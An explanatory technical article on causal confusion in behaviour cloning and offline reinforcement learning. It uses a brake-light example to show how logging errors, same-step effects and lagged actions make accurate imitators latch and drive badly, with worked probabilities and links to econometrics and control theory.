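# Causal confusion in reinforcement learning when a state variable is an effect of the agent's own action

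## What goes wrong when a policy reads the brake light?

Causal confusion is an error in which a machine learning system trained on recorded behaviour comes to rely on something that is correlated with the recorded action but did not cause it. It can arise wherever engineers train a driving program, a robot controller or a medical decision aid on logs of what people did, and then let it make the decisions. It concerns both reinforcement learning, which studies how to choose actions over time to earn a high score, and imitation learning, which studies how to copy an expert.

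*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) explains the error, also called causal misidentification, with a thought experiment about a car. Two neural networks of identical design learn to drive from the same film of a human driver. The first network's input is an image of the windscreen and dashboard, and the second's is the same image with the dashboard covered. Both networks are trained to match the driver's actions, and both learn to do so well. On the road, only the second network drives well.

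An indicator light on the dashboard goes on as soon as the driver presses the brake. In the training footage, the light almost perfectly indicates whether the driver is braking, so the first network learns to brake exactly when the light is on. When this network drives and a pedestrian steps out, the light is off because nothing has pressed the brake yet. The network therefore doesn't brake, and the light stays off. The second network was trained without seeing the light, so it had to learn to brake in response to pedestrians.

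The first network drove worse even though its image contained everything in the second network's image and more. De Haan and colleagues treat worse performance with more information as the telltale symptom of causal confusion, and they and others later found it in video games and simulated driving.

### States, actions and policies

In reinforcement learning, an agent (here the driving program) interacts with an environment (the car and the road) over a series of time steps. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard order of events. At step t, the agent observes the current state, sₜ, and selects an action, aₜ. It then observes the next state, sₜ₊₁, and a reward, rₜ, a number scoring how well the step went. For the car, the state is the camera image, the action is to brake or not, and the reward might be a point for each metre travelled, with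 a large penalty for a collision.

A policy is the rule that turns states into actions. Textbooks write it π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. The usual goal is a policy with the highest expected total reward, often with later rewards weighted slightly less than earlier ones. A camera image is only an observation, while the state is the full condition of the world, including things the image doesn't show, such as a child hidden behind a parked van. Many texts treat the two as the same, which is harmless unless the image is missing something important.

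This order of events assumes that the state comes before the action. A policy may use anything in sₜ to choose aₜ because, by convention, all of it was observable before the choice. A light that the braking switched on does not belong in the state before the braking, but it can end up there because of how sensors and logging software assign times to what they record.

Reinforcement learning normally proceeds by trial and error, which would endanger pedestrians. Behaviour cloning and offline reinforcement learning instead learn from fixed recordings, without acting during training. Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to train a network to predict an expert's action from the state. Both networks in the thought experiment are behaviour clones. Offline reinforcement learning also uses recorded rewards, and it aims for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. The survey *Reinforcement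 Learning* (2024) classifies behaviour cloning as the simplest offline reinforcement learning method. However, behaviour cloning needs a good expert to copy, while methods that use rewards can also learn from mediocre driving.

### Seeing the light on and switching it on

A causal graph shows each variable as a node and each direct influence as an arrow from cause to effect. In the reading that Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give, an arrow from one variable to another means that the second "listens to" the first for its value. The variables with arrows into a node are that node's parents, and no chain of arrows may lead back to its own starting point. For the filmed driver, a bare-bones graph is a chain:

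pedestrian → brake → light

The graph also says how to compute probabilities. Each variable depends directly only on its parents, so the probability of any combination of the three is a product with one factor per variable:

P(pedestrian) × P(brake | pedestrian) × P(light | brake)

The film alone cannot show which way these arrows point. If both are reversed, so that the light causes the braking and the braking causes the pedestrian, the new graph fits the film equally well. Both graphs imply only one thing about the frequencies, which is that the light adds no information about the pedestrian once we know whether the driver braked. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) make this point in *Causal Machine Learning* with a graph in which slippery pavements cause rain. That graph summarises the statistics adequately even though its causal story is absurd.

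The direction of the arrows starts to matter when someone sets a variable from outside, which is called an intervention and written do(X = x). Kaddour and colleagues use the example of a farmer's lawn sprinkler, whose running time depends on the season. Seeing the sprinkler on is evidence about the time of year, but turning it on is not, because the farmer, rather than the season, then determines whether it runs. An intervention on X deletes every arrow that points into X, leaves the other arrows in the graph alone, and removes X's own factor from the product.

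Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the driver brakes in 5 per cent of the frames and the light never fails. The driver is braking in every frame where the light is on, so P(brake | light on) = 1. Now suppose a passenger wires the light permanently on. This removes the third factor from the product and leaves the other two unchanged. The driver still responds to the road, so P(brake | do(light on)) is 5 per cent, the same as the rate of braking before the rewiring. Pressing the brake does switch on the light, so P(light on | brake) and P(light on | do(brake)) both equal 1.

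De Haan and colleagues propose the same experiment on the expert: switch the light on or off and watch what the driver does. This would show that the light has no influence on the braking. They argue that a policy which has to cope with changed situations needs P(action | do(state)), the probability that the expert would take an action if the state were set by intervention. Behaviour cloning instead estimates P(action | state) from recorded driving. The two probabilities are the same for the pedestrian but very different for the light.

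The distinction also applies to a trained model's own actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) describes a game with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on the expert's games, but without the prize's location, correctly predicts that whichever box the expert opens will contain the prize. When the model itself has to choose, it doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. If it then treats its own pick as another observation of the expert, it predicts a prize with certainty. If it treats the pick as an intervention, it predicts a prize with probability one half, which is correct because its pick, unlike the expert's, carries no information about where the prize is.

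### Three sources of the correlation

A variable such as the brake light can be correlated with the recorded action, without causing it, for at least three reasons.

- A **same-step effect** is a variable that the action produced but that the record stores under the same time index, as if the agent had seen it before acting.
- A **lagged effect** is a variable that the agent really can see before the present action, and that an earlier action produced.
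- A **hidden common cause**, also called an unobserved confounder, is something missing from the learner's data that influenced both the recorded action and another variable, as the location of the prize did in the game with the boxes.

The brake light has served as an example of a same-step effect, a lagged effect, and a hidden common cause. In de Haan and colleagues' story, the light comes on immediately when the driver brakes, so it would be a same-step effect in a film that pairs each action with the image from the same instant. In their formal graph, however, the previous state and the previous action feed into every part of the current state, which makes the light a lagged effect. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) starts from the lagged version, in which the light predicts braking in later steps, and then models the hazard on the road as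 a hidden cause of both the braking and the light.

The hidden common cause reading doesn't fit the original story well. The hazard is visible through the windscreen, which is why the second network drives well. A better example would be a driver who brakes at the sound of a horn when the recording has no sound. Covering the dashboard would not help a network trained on that recording, because the images never contained the information it needs.

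### Why unseen film does not expose the fault

The standard check in supervised learning is to train on part of the data and measure the errors on the rest. The first network would pass easily. The light goes on with the brake in the held-out frames just as it does in the training frames, so a network that relies on the light predicts the driver's actions well in both. De Haan and colleagues point out more generally that when the training and test data come from the same distribution, a learner can ignore the difference between causes and mere correlates without losing accuracy, because the same correlations hold in the test data.

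Relying on the brake light is appropriate for some tasks. If an insurer wants a program to report from video whether a driver was braking at the moment of a crash, it helps if the video shows the dashboard, because the light is excellent evidence of what the driver did. The light is useless, however, when the program has to do the braking itself.

The probability of a whole drive is the probability of the first state, multiplied at each step by the policy, π(aₜ | sₜ), and by the probability of the next state given the current state and action. The car and the road determine this second factor. Letting the network drive replaces only the policy, but each state depends on the action before it, so the new policy also changes which states occur and in what combinations. This difference between the situations in the training data and those that the learned policy meets or creates is called distribution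 shift.

In the version where the light shows whether the brake was down one step earlier, suppose a driver brakes once, for 50 frames in the middle of a 1,000-frame film. The rule "brake if the light is on" disagrees with the driver in exactly two frames, the first frame of the braking and the first frame after it. The rule therefore matches the driver in 99.8 per cent of frames, and would do about as well on unseen film of similar driving. But when the rule controls the car, the car never brakes if the light is off at the start, and never releases the brake if the light is on. The two frames the rule got wrong were the only two in which the driver changed what he was doing, and they barely affect an average over 1,000 frames.

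Some correlates don't fail the way the brake light does. A network that brakes for a pedestrian's shadow also relies on something that did not cause the driver's braking, but its own actions do not separate shadows from pedestrians, so it might drive quite well on a sunny day. De Haan and colleagues say that a policy must rely only on the true causes of the expert's actions to be as robust as possible. That is the right standard if anything in the image might change, and the shadow network will eventually encounter cloudy weather. The brake light is a more urgent problem because the policy breaks the correlation simply by taking over the pedal, even if the weather stays the same.

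A behaviour clone is supposed to do what the expert did, and a perfect clone would see much the same states, so any distribution shift is unintended. Offline reinforcement learning departs from the data deliberately because, as Levine and colleagues point out, a learned policy can do better than the recorded behaviour only by acting differently. The learner therefore has to estimate what would happen under courses of action that are not in the record. When the state includes a same-step effect of the action, some of these estimates cannot be made from the data. To judge whether braking was worthwhile, the learner must compare braking with not braking in the same state. If the state includes a brake light that matches the recorded action in every frame, the data contain no state in which the driver sometimes braked and sometimes did not.

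## How can an action's effect be recorded in the same time step?

A state that contains the result of the action chosen in it ought to be impossible. Reinforcement learning problems usually take the form of a Markov decision process, in which the agent sees each state before it chooses an action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, writes the sequence of states, actions and rewards as:

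S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂, S₂, A₂, R₃, …

A single function describes how the environment responds:

p(s′, r | s, a) = Pr{Sₜ = s′, Rₜ = r | Sₜ₋₁ = s, Aₜ₋₁ = a}

In a decision process, an action always comes one step before the state it influences, so Aₜ cannot affect Sₜ. If the brake light in row t of a dataset depends on the braking in row t, the row does not correspond to step t of a decision process. The person or program that numbered the rows assigned the wrong step to at least one column.

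Such mistakes are easy to make because loggers usually number their rows by the clock, while a step is a stage in a sequence of decisions. The chapter points out that a step need not last any fixed amount of time. A logger that writes 20 rows a second gives one number to everything that happens within the same 50 milliseconds, even if the driver presses the brake halfway through. Chess records rarely have this problem because the position doesn't change until a player moves, whereas a car keeps moving while its driver decides.

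An action and its result can share a time index. Sutton and Barto write Rₜ₊₁ for the reward that follows Aₜ, while Levine and colleagues write rₜ for the reward that follows aₜ. Both conventions are common. The second causes no trouble as long as readers remember that the reward comes after the action, and the policy that chooses aₜ doesn't take rₜ as an input.

### How the late reading gets in

Suppose the logger in the filmed car reads its sensors one after another and then saves a row:

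0 ms: camera image → 20 ms: driver presses brake → 21 ms: light goes on → 45 ms: logger reads light → 50 ms: logger saves row t

Each reading is accurate, but the image was taken before the press and the light reading after it. A similar mistake is easy to make with reinforcement learning software. The standard step function takes an action and returns the observation that follows. If a loop calls this function and then saves the action and the observation together, it pairs every action with its own result.

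Late logging can make one column of the data unusable and leave the next one usable, depending on how quickly the action affects each variable. The brake light has changed completely 25 milliseconds after the brake is pressed, while the car's speed has hardly changed. A reading of the outside temperature could arrive an hour late and still show no effect of the braking.

Averaging over a window of time can also mix causes with effects. Take a house where someone turns on the heating at 12:20:

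12:00: 16° → 12:15: 16° → 12:20: heating on → 12:30: 20° → 12:45: 20°

The average for the hour is 18°, so the hourly row reads "18°, heating on". But the person turned on the heating at 16°, and the heating raised the average by two degrees, which hides the reading that prompted the decision. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) separate the observation from the action by taking the observation from the window [tₖ, tₖ₊₁) and the action from the next window, [tₖ₊₁, tₖ₊₂). But a reading that prompted an action in the same window then appears to come after that action, as Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) found with hospital records in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*.

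Companies often log states and actions separately and combine them later. Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2018), in *Horizon*, describe a reinforcement learning platform at Facebook that has to do this, because production systems log data as it comes in. Suppose an engineer joins a table of light readings to a table of brake presses by rounding all times to the nearest second:

10:00:03.4: light off → 10:00:04.2: brake → 10:00:04.4: light on

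The press and the second reading both round to 10:00:04, so the join pairs them. The engineer should have used the latest reading from before the press, which was "off". Even exact timestamps can give the wrong order if the two tables come from machines whose clocks differ by a few tenths of a second.

Horizon's input format calls for state features that are independent of the action, and Gauci and colleagues warn that engineers new to reinforcement learning can easily prepare unsuitable data by accident. Their platform includes a screening tool that trains a model to predict the next state and the reward from the current state and action, then masks each input in turn and measures how much worse the predictions become. They report that the tool has caught many badly defined problems, but none of the checks they describe tests whether a reading came before the action. A same-step effect might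 even mislead the tool. If the light reveals the action, the model can make its predictions without the action as an input, so the action may look unimportant. An engineer would then look for the fault in the choice of actions instead of in the state.

Off-by-one errors arise because an episode with three actions has four observations, one before each action and one at the end:

o₀ → a₀ → o₁ → a₁ → o₂ → a₂ → o₃

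The Farama Foundation's *Dataset Standards*, the documentation for Minari, a library of recorded datasets, specifies this layout. To train a behaviour clone, a programmer needs a list of observations and a list of actions of equal length. Dropping the last observation gives the correct pairs, (o₀, a₀), (o₁, a₁) and (o₂, a₂). Dropping the first gives (o₁, a₀), (o₂, a₁) and (o₃, a₂), which pairs each action with the observation that followed it. The lists have the same length either way, so the program runs without an error message.

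Datasets also differ in what they count as a step. *RLDS* (Ramos, Girgin and colleagues, 2021) presents a standard format from Google that stores each step as state, action, reward, with tools for converting it to reward, state, action. Confusing the two orders still pairs each observation with the right action but puts the reward in the wrong step. This matters if the policy takes the latest reward as an input, as some policies with memory do. The reward comes before the action in a reward-state-action step, but in a state-action-reward step the action produces it, so a policy that uses it as an input is given an effect of the same step's action.

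Ramos and colleagues say that inconsistent definitions of a step may cause errors. Ramos and Hussenot (2021), in *RLDS*, a blog post announcing the format, add that small differences between formats can introduce subtle bugs that are very difficult to identify. This claim is based on the experience of people who build such tools, not on a measured error rate. It is plausible because a same-step effect makes a behaviour clone's predictions more accurate, and few programmers look for a bug when accuracy improves.

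### Restoring the order inside a step

The remedy on paper is to split the row in two. Let xₜ be everything the agent could observe before acting, and let yₜ be the readings taken afterwards. The graph for one step is then:

xₜ → aₜ → yₜ, with a further arrow xₜ → yₜ

The further arrow is there because the situation before the action also affects the later readings. A car's speed after braking, for example, depends on its speed before. The graph contains no loop, and the probability of the step is a product of three factors:

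P(xₜ) × π(aₜ | xₜ) × P(yₜ | xₜ, aₜ)

The middle factor describes the driver and the last one describes the car. If a dataset labels xₜ and yₜ together as "the state", a behaviour clone will estimate P(aₜ | xₜ, yₜ), which mixes the two factors. If yₜ is a light that never fails, this probability is always 0 or 1 and depends only on how the light is wired, not on the driver's reasons for braking.

The brake light can also appear in the graph legitimately. Once step t is over, yₜ is an ordinary observation and can be part of xₜ₊₁. The data can therefore include the light in one column as a same-step effect of the current brake press and in another as a lagged effect of the previous press.

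### Two versions of the brake light

In de Haan and colleagues' example, the light is an effect of the action in the same time step, but in their formal graph it is an effect of the previous step's action. The graph has arrows from parts of the state Xₜ to the action Aₜ, and from Zₜ = [Xₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁] to every part of Xₜ, but none from Aₜ to Xₜ.

Their experiments test lagged effects, as in the graph. In two simple control tasks, they added the expert's previous action to the numbers that made up the state. In three Atari video games, they drew a symbol for the previous action on the screen. They describe this as a proxy for cases like the car, where traces of past actions are visible in the state. The experiments therefore do not directly test the light in the story.

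Some of the theory applies to both versions. P(action | do(state)) is still the right target when the light is a same-step effect, because intervening on the light also removes the arrow to it from the present action.

De Haan and colleagues make a second claim that depends on the graph. In theory, they say, a part of the state is a cause of the action exactly when it adds information about the action beyond what the previous state and action provide. A same-step light passes this test because it reveals a decision that the driver has only just made, so it would count as a cause of braking although it is an effect. In practice, de Haan and colleagues reject the test for a different reason, that it can miss real causes when the past fully determines them.

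The two versions also behave differently once the policy is driving. A lagged light exists when the policy has to choose, and it shows what the policy itself did a moment ago. A policy that brakes when the light is on will then repeat its own last action, which is called latching. A same-step light does not exist yet when the policy has to choose, but the network still needs a number for that input, and the result depends on what the engineers supply:

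- If they supply the most recent reading, the input becomes a lagged effect and the policy latches, even though its training data contained no lagged light.
- If they supply a default value of "off", the policy never brakes.
- If they supply the average from the training data, the input might be 0.05, which is neither on nor off. The network never saw such a value in training, so its behaviour is hard to predict.

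In the earlier 1,000-frame example, the lagged rule disagreed with the driver in the two frames where he changed what he was doing. A same-step rule would agree in all 1,000. Perfect accuracy at such changes is therefore a good reason to check the timestamps. If the column is a same-step effect, removing it from the policy's inputs loses nothing, because no working policy could have used it. A lagged light is harder to deal with because the previous action can be useful information. A driver who is already braking may need to act differently from one who isn't.

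### Older versions of the problem in economics

Economists met this problem long before reinforcement learning existed, because they often have quarterly or annual figures about people who react within days. Trygve Haavelmo's *The Statistical Implications of a System of Simultaneous Equations* (1943) considers two variables that influence each other in the same period:

y = ax + ε₁ and x = by + ε₂

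Here ε₁ and ε₂ stand for all other influences. Haavelmo showed that fitting the first equation on its own does not generally recover a. Anything that raises y also changes x through the second equation, so x is correlated with ε₁. If ε₁ and ε₂ are independent, with variances σ₁² and σ₂², then in a large sample the fitted slope approaches:

(aσ₂² + bσ₁²) / (σ₂² + b²σ₁²)

Now let y be the braking and x the light. The light has no influence on the driver, so a = 0. The light follows the brake exactly, so b = 1 and σ₂² = 0. The formula then gives a regression slope of 1, even though the true influence of the light on the braking is zero.

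A system of equations is recursive if its equations can be ordered so that each variable depends only on variables earlier in that order, like xₜ, aₜ and yₜ above. In *Recursive vs. Nonrecursive Systems* (1960), Robert Strotz and Herman Wold argued that the causal meaning of such a system is straightforward, while equations in which variables determine each other at the same time need more careful interpretation. They represented an intervention that sets a variable from outside by removing that variable's equation, which has the same effect as deleting the arrows into it.

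Clive Granger's *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods* (1969) deals with influences that seem to take no time at all. In a simplified form of Granger's model, one variable depends on the present and past of another:

xₜ = b₀yₜ + b₁yₜ₋₁ + c₁xₜ₋₁ + εₜ

If b₀ is not zero, y appears to affect x instantaneously. Granger suggested that this often happens because the data are recorded too slowly or because other relevant variables are left out. These omitted variables include what this field now calls hidden common causes.

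Simple arithmetic shows how slow recording creates the appearance. Suppose an action in one minute adds b to a reading in the next minute, and somebody adds up both over each hour:

total reading = b × (total action − action in this hour's last minute + action in the previous hour's last minute)

Of the 60 actions that contribute to the hour's total reading, 59 took place in the same hour, so the one-minute delay between an action and its effect is almost invisible in the hourly data.

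Averaging can mislead a learner even when the model allows for effects inside the window. Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making*, simulated a spring that received occasional pushes. Pushes were more likely after low readings of the spring's position, and each reading had a one-in-five chance of reaching the learner. Schulam and Saria then averaged the readings over windows of 10, 20 or 25 simulation ticks and estimated the effect of a push. With the two longest windows, when pushes depended strongly enough on the readings, the estimated effect on position had the wrong sign, so a push one way appeared to move the spring the other way.

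The error arose because the averages hid the individual low readings that had prompted the pushes. Misplaced effects do not explain it, because their model kept every push at its own tick and allowed it to change later readings in the same window. Every model estimated the effect accurately when the pushes did not depend on the readings. Models that used the original readings at their original times were accurate whatever the pushes depended on. An engineer who corrects the order of the columns but keeps long averages may therefore still get the wrong answer.

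### Direct feedthrough in control theory

Control engineers avoid some of this confusion by giving the state and the measurement different symbols. In a standard linear model, uₜ is the input (the action), xₜ is the state and yₜ is the measured output:

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ and yₜ = Cxₜ + Duₜ

The term Duₜ, called direct feedthrough, is the part of the current output that comes directly from the current input. As in a Markov decision process, uₜ affects the next state, xₜ₊₁, and not the current one, but it can affect the current measurement. For the brake light, C = 0 and D = 1. The light is a valid output, but storing it as part of the state causes problems.

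If a controller also computes its input from the output at the same instant, uₜ = Kyₜ, each quantity depends on the other. Engineers call this an algebraic loop. When all the quantities are single numbers, substituting one equation into the other gives:

(1 − KD)uₜ = KCxₜ

This equation has exactly one solution unless KD = 1. For a policy that brakes whenever the light is on, K = 1, D = 1 and C = 0, so the equation becomes 0 × uₜ = 0, which every action satisfies. Both braking with the light on and not braking with the light off are consistent, whether or not there is a pedestrian in the road.

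A common way to break an algebraic loop is to add a delay, so that the controller uses the previous output, uₜ = Kyₜ₋₁. For the brake light this gives uₜ = uₜ₋₁, which now has a definite solution but makes the car repeat its previous action.

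## Why does an accurate prediction of the expert make a bad policy?

A small invented example shows how a policy can predict a driver almost perfectly and still drive badly. At each time step a hazard, such as a pedestrian in the road, is either present or absent. When the road is clear, a hazard begins at the next step with probability 0.02. When there is a hazard, it ends at the next step with probability 0.08. In the long run hazards begin as often as they end, so the share h of steps with a hazard satisfies:

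0.02 × (1 − h) = 0.08 × h

This gives h = 0.2, so a hazard is present 20 per cent of the time. If a step lasts half a second, the average hazard lasts about six seconds and the average gap between hazards is 25 seconds.

The recorded driver brakes in exactly the steps where a hazard is present. The learner sees only a brake light and a hazard detector that is right 95 per cent of the time, whether or not there is a hazard. The detector's errors are independent from one step to the next. The car's actions don't affect when hazards appear or disappear, which is unrealistic but simplifies the arithmetic.

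### Four ways to predict the driver

A behaviour clone that makes as few errors as possible on the recording picks the more probable action for each combination of inputs. If the detector is its only input, it should brake whenever the detector fires, and it matches the driver in 95 per cent of steps.

If we replace the detector with a lagged light, which shows whether the driver was braking one step earlier, copying the light is wrong only when a hazard has just begun or just ended. That happens in 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.08 = 3.2 per cent of steps, so copying it is 96.8 per cent accurate.

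A clone with both inputs has four cases to consider. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hazard in each:

| Lagged light | Detector | Share of recorded steps | Probability of a hazard | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | silent | 74.6% | 0.001 | no braking |
| off | fires | 5.4% | 0.28 | no braking |
| on | silent | 2.4% | 0.38 | no braking |
| on | fires | 17.6% | 0.995 | braking |

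The best rule is to brake only if the light is on and the detector fires, which is right in 97.4 per cent of steps. If the light is instead from the same step, copying it is right every time.

### The same four policies on the road

Each policy now takes over the car with the brake off. For the same-step light, the engineers supply the latest reading they have, which is "off".

| Inputs | Accuracy on recorded driving | Hazard steps in which the policy brakes |
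|---|---|---|
| Detector | 95% | 95% |
| Lagged light | 96.8% | 0% |
| Lagged light and detector | 97.4% | 0% |
| Same-step light | 100% | 0% |

About 200 of 1,000 steps have a hazard. The detector policy brakes in 190 of them, and needlessly in 40 of the other 800. The other three policies never brake. An engineer who chose among the four by their accuracy on recorded driving would reject the detector policy, even though it is the only one that brakes for hazards.

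It is easy to see why the two policies that just copy a light fail. The combined policy is more surprising, because it has a good detector and still ignores it. When the light is off and the detector fires, it calculates:

P(hazard | light off, detector fires) = (0.02 × 0.95) / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.28

This is correct for the recorded driver. If the driver was not braking a moment ago, there was no hazard a moment ago. New hazards are rarer than false alarms, so the alarm is probably false.

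On the road, however, the light is off because the policy has not braked, which carries no information about hazards. The calculation should start from the overall rate of 20 per cent:

P(hazard | do(light off), detector fires) = (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.83

The policy should brake, but it uses the first number and doesn't. The light stays off, so the policy makes the same calculation at the next alarm.

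*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) derives latching from the same mistake. In its test, an expert repeatedly chooses among five slot-machine arms and knows which one is correct. The learner does not know, but after each pull it gets a signal that is sometimes wrong. A learner trained only on recordings works out which arm is correct by combining those signals with the probability that the expert would have made the pulls so far. When it applies that second factor to its own pulls, it treats a random first choice as expert advice, just as in the game with the two boxes. Where this method failed, the learner kept repeating its first arm and succeeded in only a fifth of the games, even after 2,000 pulls. Leaving the factor out for the learner's own pulls gives the right probabilities.

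A longer memory would not help the combined driving policy. In the recording, the lagged light shows exactly whether there was a hazard one step ago, so older detector readings don't improve the prediction. Even if the detector fired 20 times in a row, the best predictor would still put the probability of a hazard at 0.28. If false alarms tend to come in runs, a longer memory makes the policy worse. In the recording, a detector that keeps firing while the driver stays off the brake is giving a false alarm, so the clone learns to give less weight to a persistent alarm than to a new one.

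### When the detector can overrule the light

Let p be the probability that a hazard begins and e the detector's error rate. With the light off and the detector firing, a hazard is more likely than not if:

p(1 − e) > (1 − p)e

The term pe cancels from both sides, leaving p > e. The combined policy can therefore start braking only if the detector is wrong less often than hazards begin. Here the detector is wrong in 5 per cent of steps and hazards begin in 2 per cent of clear steps, so the policy never starts braking.

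The same algebra shows that the policy can release the brake if hazards end more often than the detector errs, which is true here (8 per cent against 5 per cent). If the brake is on when the policy takes over, the policy releases it the first time the detector is silent, possibly in the middle of a hazard, and never brakes again.

The policy changes abruptly at the threshold. When the detector errs in 1.9 per cent of steps, the best combined rule is to follow the detector. This rule matches the recorded driver in 98.1 per cent of steps and, on the road, brakes in 98.1 per cent of hazard steps. When the detector errs in 2.1 per cent of steps, the policy still matches the recorded driver in 98.0 per cent of steps, but it never brakes on the road. Swamy and colleagues found similar sharp transitions in the slot-machine game, where a slight change in how noisy the signals were could turn success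 into failure.

The exact threshold is specific to this example, but the conditions that produce latching are common. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) proposes two: the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time, and the learner can easily recover past actions from what it observes. The second condition can hold without a brake light, because two successive camera frames can show whether a car was braking or accelerating. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) lists "copycat" and "inertia" among the names researchers have given the problem.

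### Shorter time steps make latching more likely

How often the logger writes a row can determine whether a recording leads to latching, even with the same driver on the same road. Halving the step to a quarter of a second roughly halves the probabilities that a hazard begins or ends in a step, to about 0.01 and 0.04. If the detector still errs in 5 per cent of its readings, it now errs more often than hazards begin and more often than they end, so the best combined rule ignores it and copies the light. Accuracy on the recording rises to 98.4 per cent because consecutive steps are more alike.

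Real controllers often use much shorter steps. According to *Learning High-Frequency Continuous Action Chunks in Latent Space* (2026), smooth control of real robots typically requires high action frequencies, such as 60 actions per second. At that rate, hazards that are 25 seconds apart on average begin about once in 1,500 clear steps. The policy would follow the detector rather than the light only if the detector were wrong in fewer than one reading in 1,500.

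Lengthening the step to 1.5 seconds has the opposite effect. The probability that a clear road has a hazard at the next step rises to about 0.054, just above the detector's error rate. The best predictor now follows the detector and the latching disappears, but the car may react up to 1.5 seconds late. *Control Frequency Adaptation via Action Persistence in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a related trade-off for offline reinforcement learning, in which more frequent decisions allow better policies in principle but make the problem harder to learn from limited data.

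Many robot policies predict a block of actions from one observation and carry out several of them before using a new observation, a technique called action chunking. Like a longer step, chunking puts more time between decisions, and it often works better than choosing one action at a time, but the longer gap may not be the reason. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) tested policies on 90 simulated tasks and found that choosing a new action at every step, from an observation several steps old, worked at least as well as chunking. The paper attributes part of the reduction in accumulated error to the older observations. They may help because they cannot reveal the robot's latest actions.

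### Choosing actions at random

So far each policy has taken the more probable action. A policy can instead sample its action, braking with the same probability as the driver given the same inputs. If its only input is the lagged light, it starts braking with probability 0.02 when the light is off and keeps braking with probability 0.92 when the light is on.

This policy never gets stuck. In the long run it brakes 20 per cent of the time, in stretches of the same average length as the driver's. However, its braking is independent of the hazards, so it brakes in 20 per cent of the steps with a hazard and 20 per cent of those without one. An engineer who compared only how often and how long the car braked would find that it matched the human driver.

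Sampling works better if the policy also has the detector. When a hazard appears and the brake is off, this policy starts braking with a probability of about 0.27 per step, so it typically reacts a few steps late. Over a long drive it brakes in about 75 per cent of hazard steps, which is much better than never braking but worse than the 95 per cent achieved by a policy that uses the detector without the light.

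### Why more data doesn't help

Behaviour cloning looks for the policy π that minimises:

E[loss(π(X), A)]

Here X stands for the inputs and A for the expert's action, and the average is over the expert's recorded steps. The best possible answer depends only on P(A | X). With logarithmic loss, which is common for networks that output probabilities, the best answer is P(A | X) itself. With a loss that counts wrong actions, it is the most probable action given X, and with squared error, it is the average action given X.

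The formula does not account for the distribution shift when π takes over. In the example, a hazard with the light off makes up 1.6 per cent of the recorded steps, because the light is off only in the first step of each hazard. When a policy never brakes, this case makes up 20 per cent of steps. The combined policy always gets this case wrong, which barely reduces its accuracy on the recording but makes it fail on the road.

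A larger recording would give more precise estimates of the probabilities in the table, and a better optimiser would find the best rule more reliably, but both would still lead to the policy that never brakes. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) likewise distinguishes latching from over-fitting, in which a model memorises its training data and does poorly on new data, because a latching policy also has low errors on held-out recordings.

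*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) covers continuous actions, such as a steering angle. It assumes that a disturbance the expert did not see adds to the recorded action and also affects the states. Given everything that came before, the average recorded action then equals the action of the policy worth copying plus the average disturbance. If that history carries information about the disturbance, the average disturbance is not zero, and more data does not shrink it.

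### When small errors grow with the length of the drive

Statisticians call distribution shift in a model's inputs covariate shift. Its cost depends on whether one mistake leads to others. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the classic worst case. Suppose a policy errs with probability ε per step in the situations the expert meets, the drive has T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. The first mistake could come at any of the T steps, with probability at most ε at each. After it, the car may be in situations that the expert never met, where the policy may do badly for the rest of the drive and lose up to T. The total extra cost is therefore at most:

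T × ε × T = T²ε

If mistakes did not lead to further mistakes, the expected number would be only Tε.

Ross and colleagues cite an example by Matti Kääriäinen that comes close to this worst case. A program learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item, and then has to work from its own previous output. Its expected number of mistakes is:

T/2 + 1/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹) / (4ε)

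This is the number of mistakes if each error inverts all later outputs until another error inverts them back. With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, the formula gives 4.7 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors did not carry over. With 200 steps it gives 17.7, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the mistakes.

The growth is slower if the expert could recover from a mistake. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is then at most uTε, provided ε is the error rate in the situations the learned policy reaches. Recorded driving does not supply that error rate, so DAgger, the method they introduce, obtains it by asking the expert what to do in those situations.

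*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) sorts imitation problems into three regimes. In the easy regime, the learner's inputs and network can reproduce the expert's policy exactly. Enough data then brings the error to zero, so errors don't compound.

In the hard regime, the learner cannot reproduce the expert exactly and can reach situations that the expert never visited, so the recording contains no examples of how to recover from them. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) notes in an analysis of continuous control that low error on expert data guarantees a match only near the expert's own trajectories. Spencer and colleagues conclude that growth of order T²ε is unavoidable in this regime unless the learner can keep consulting the expert.

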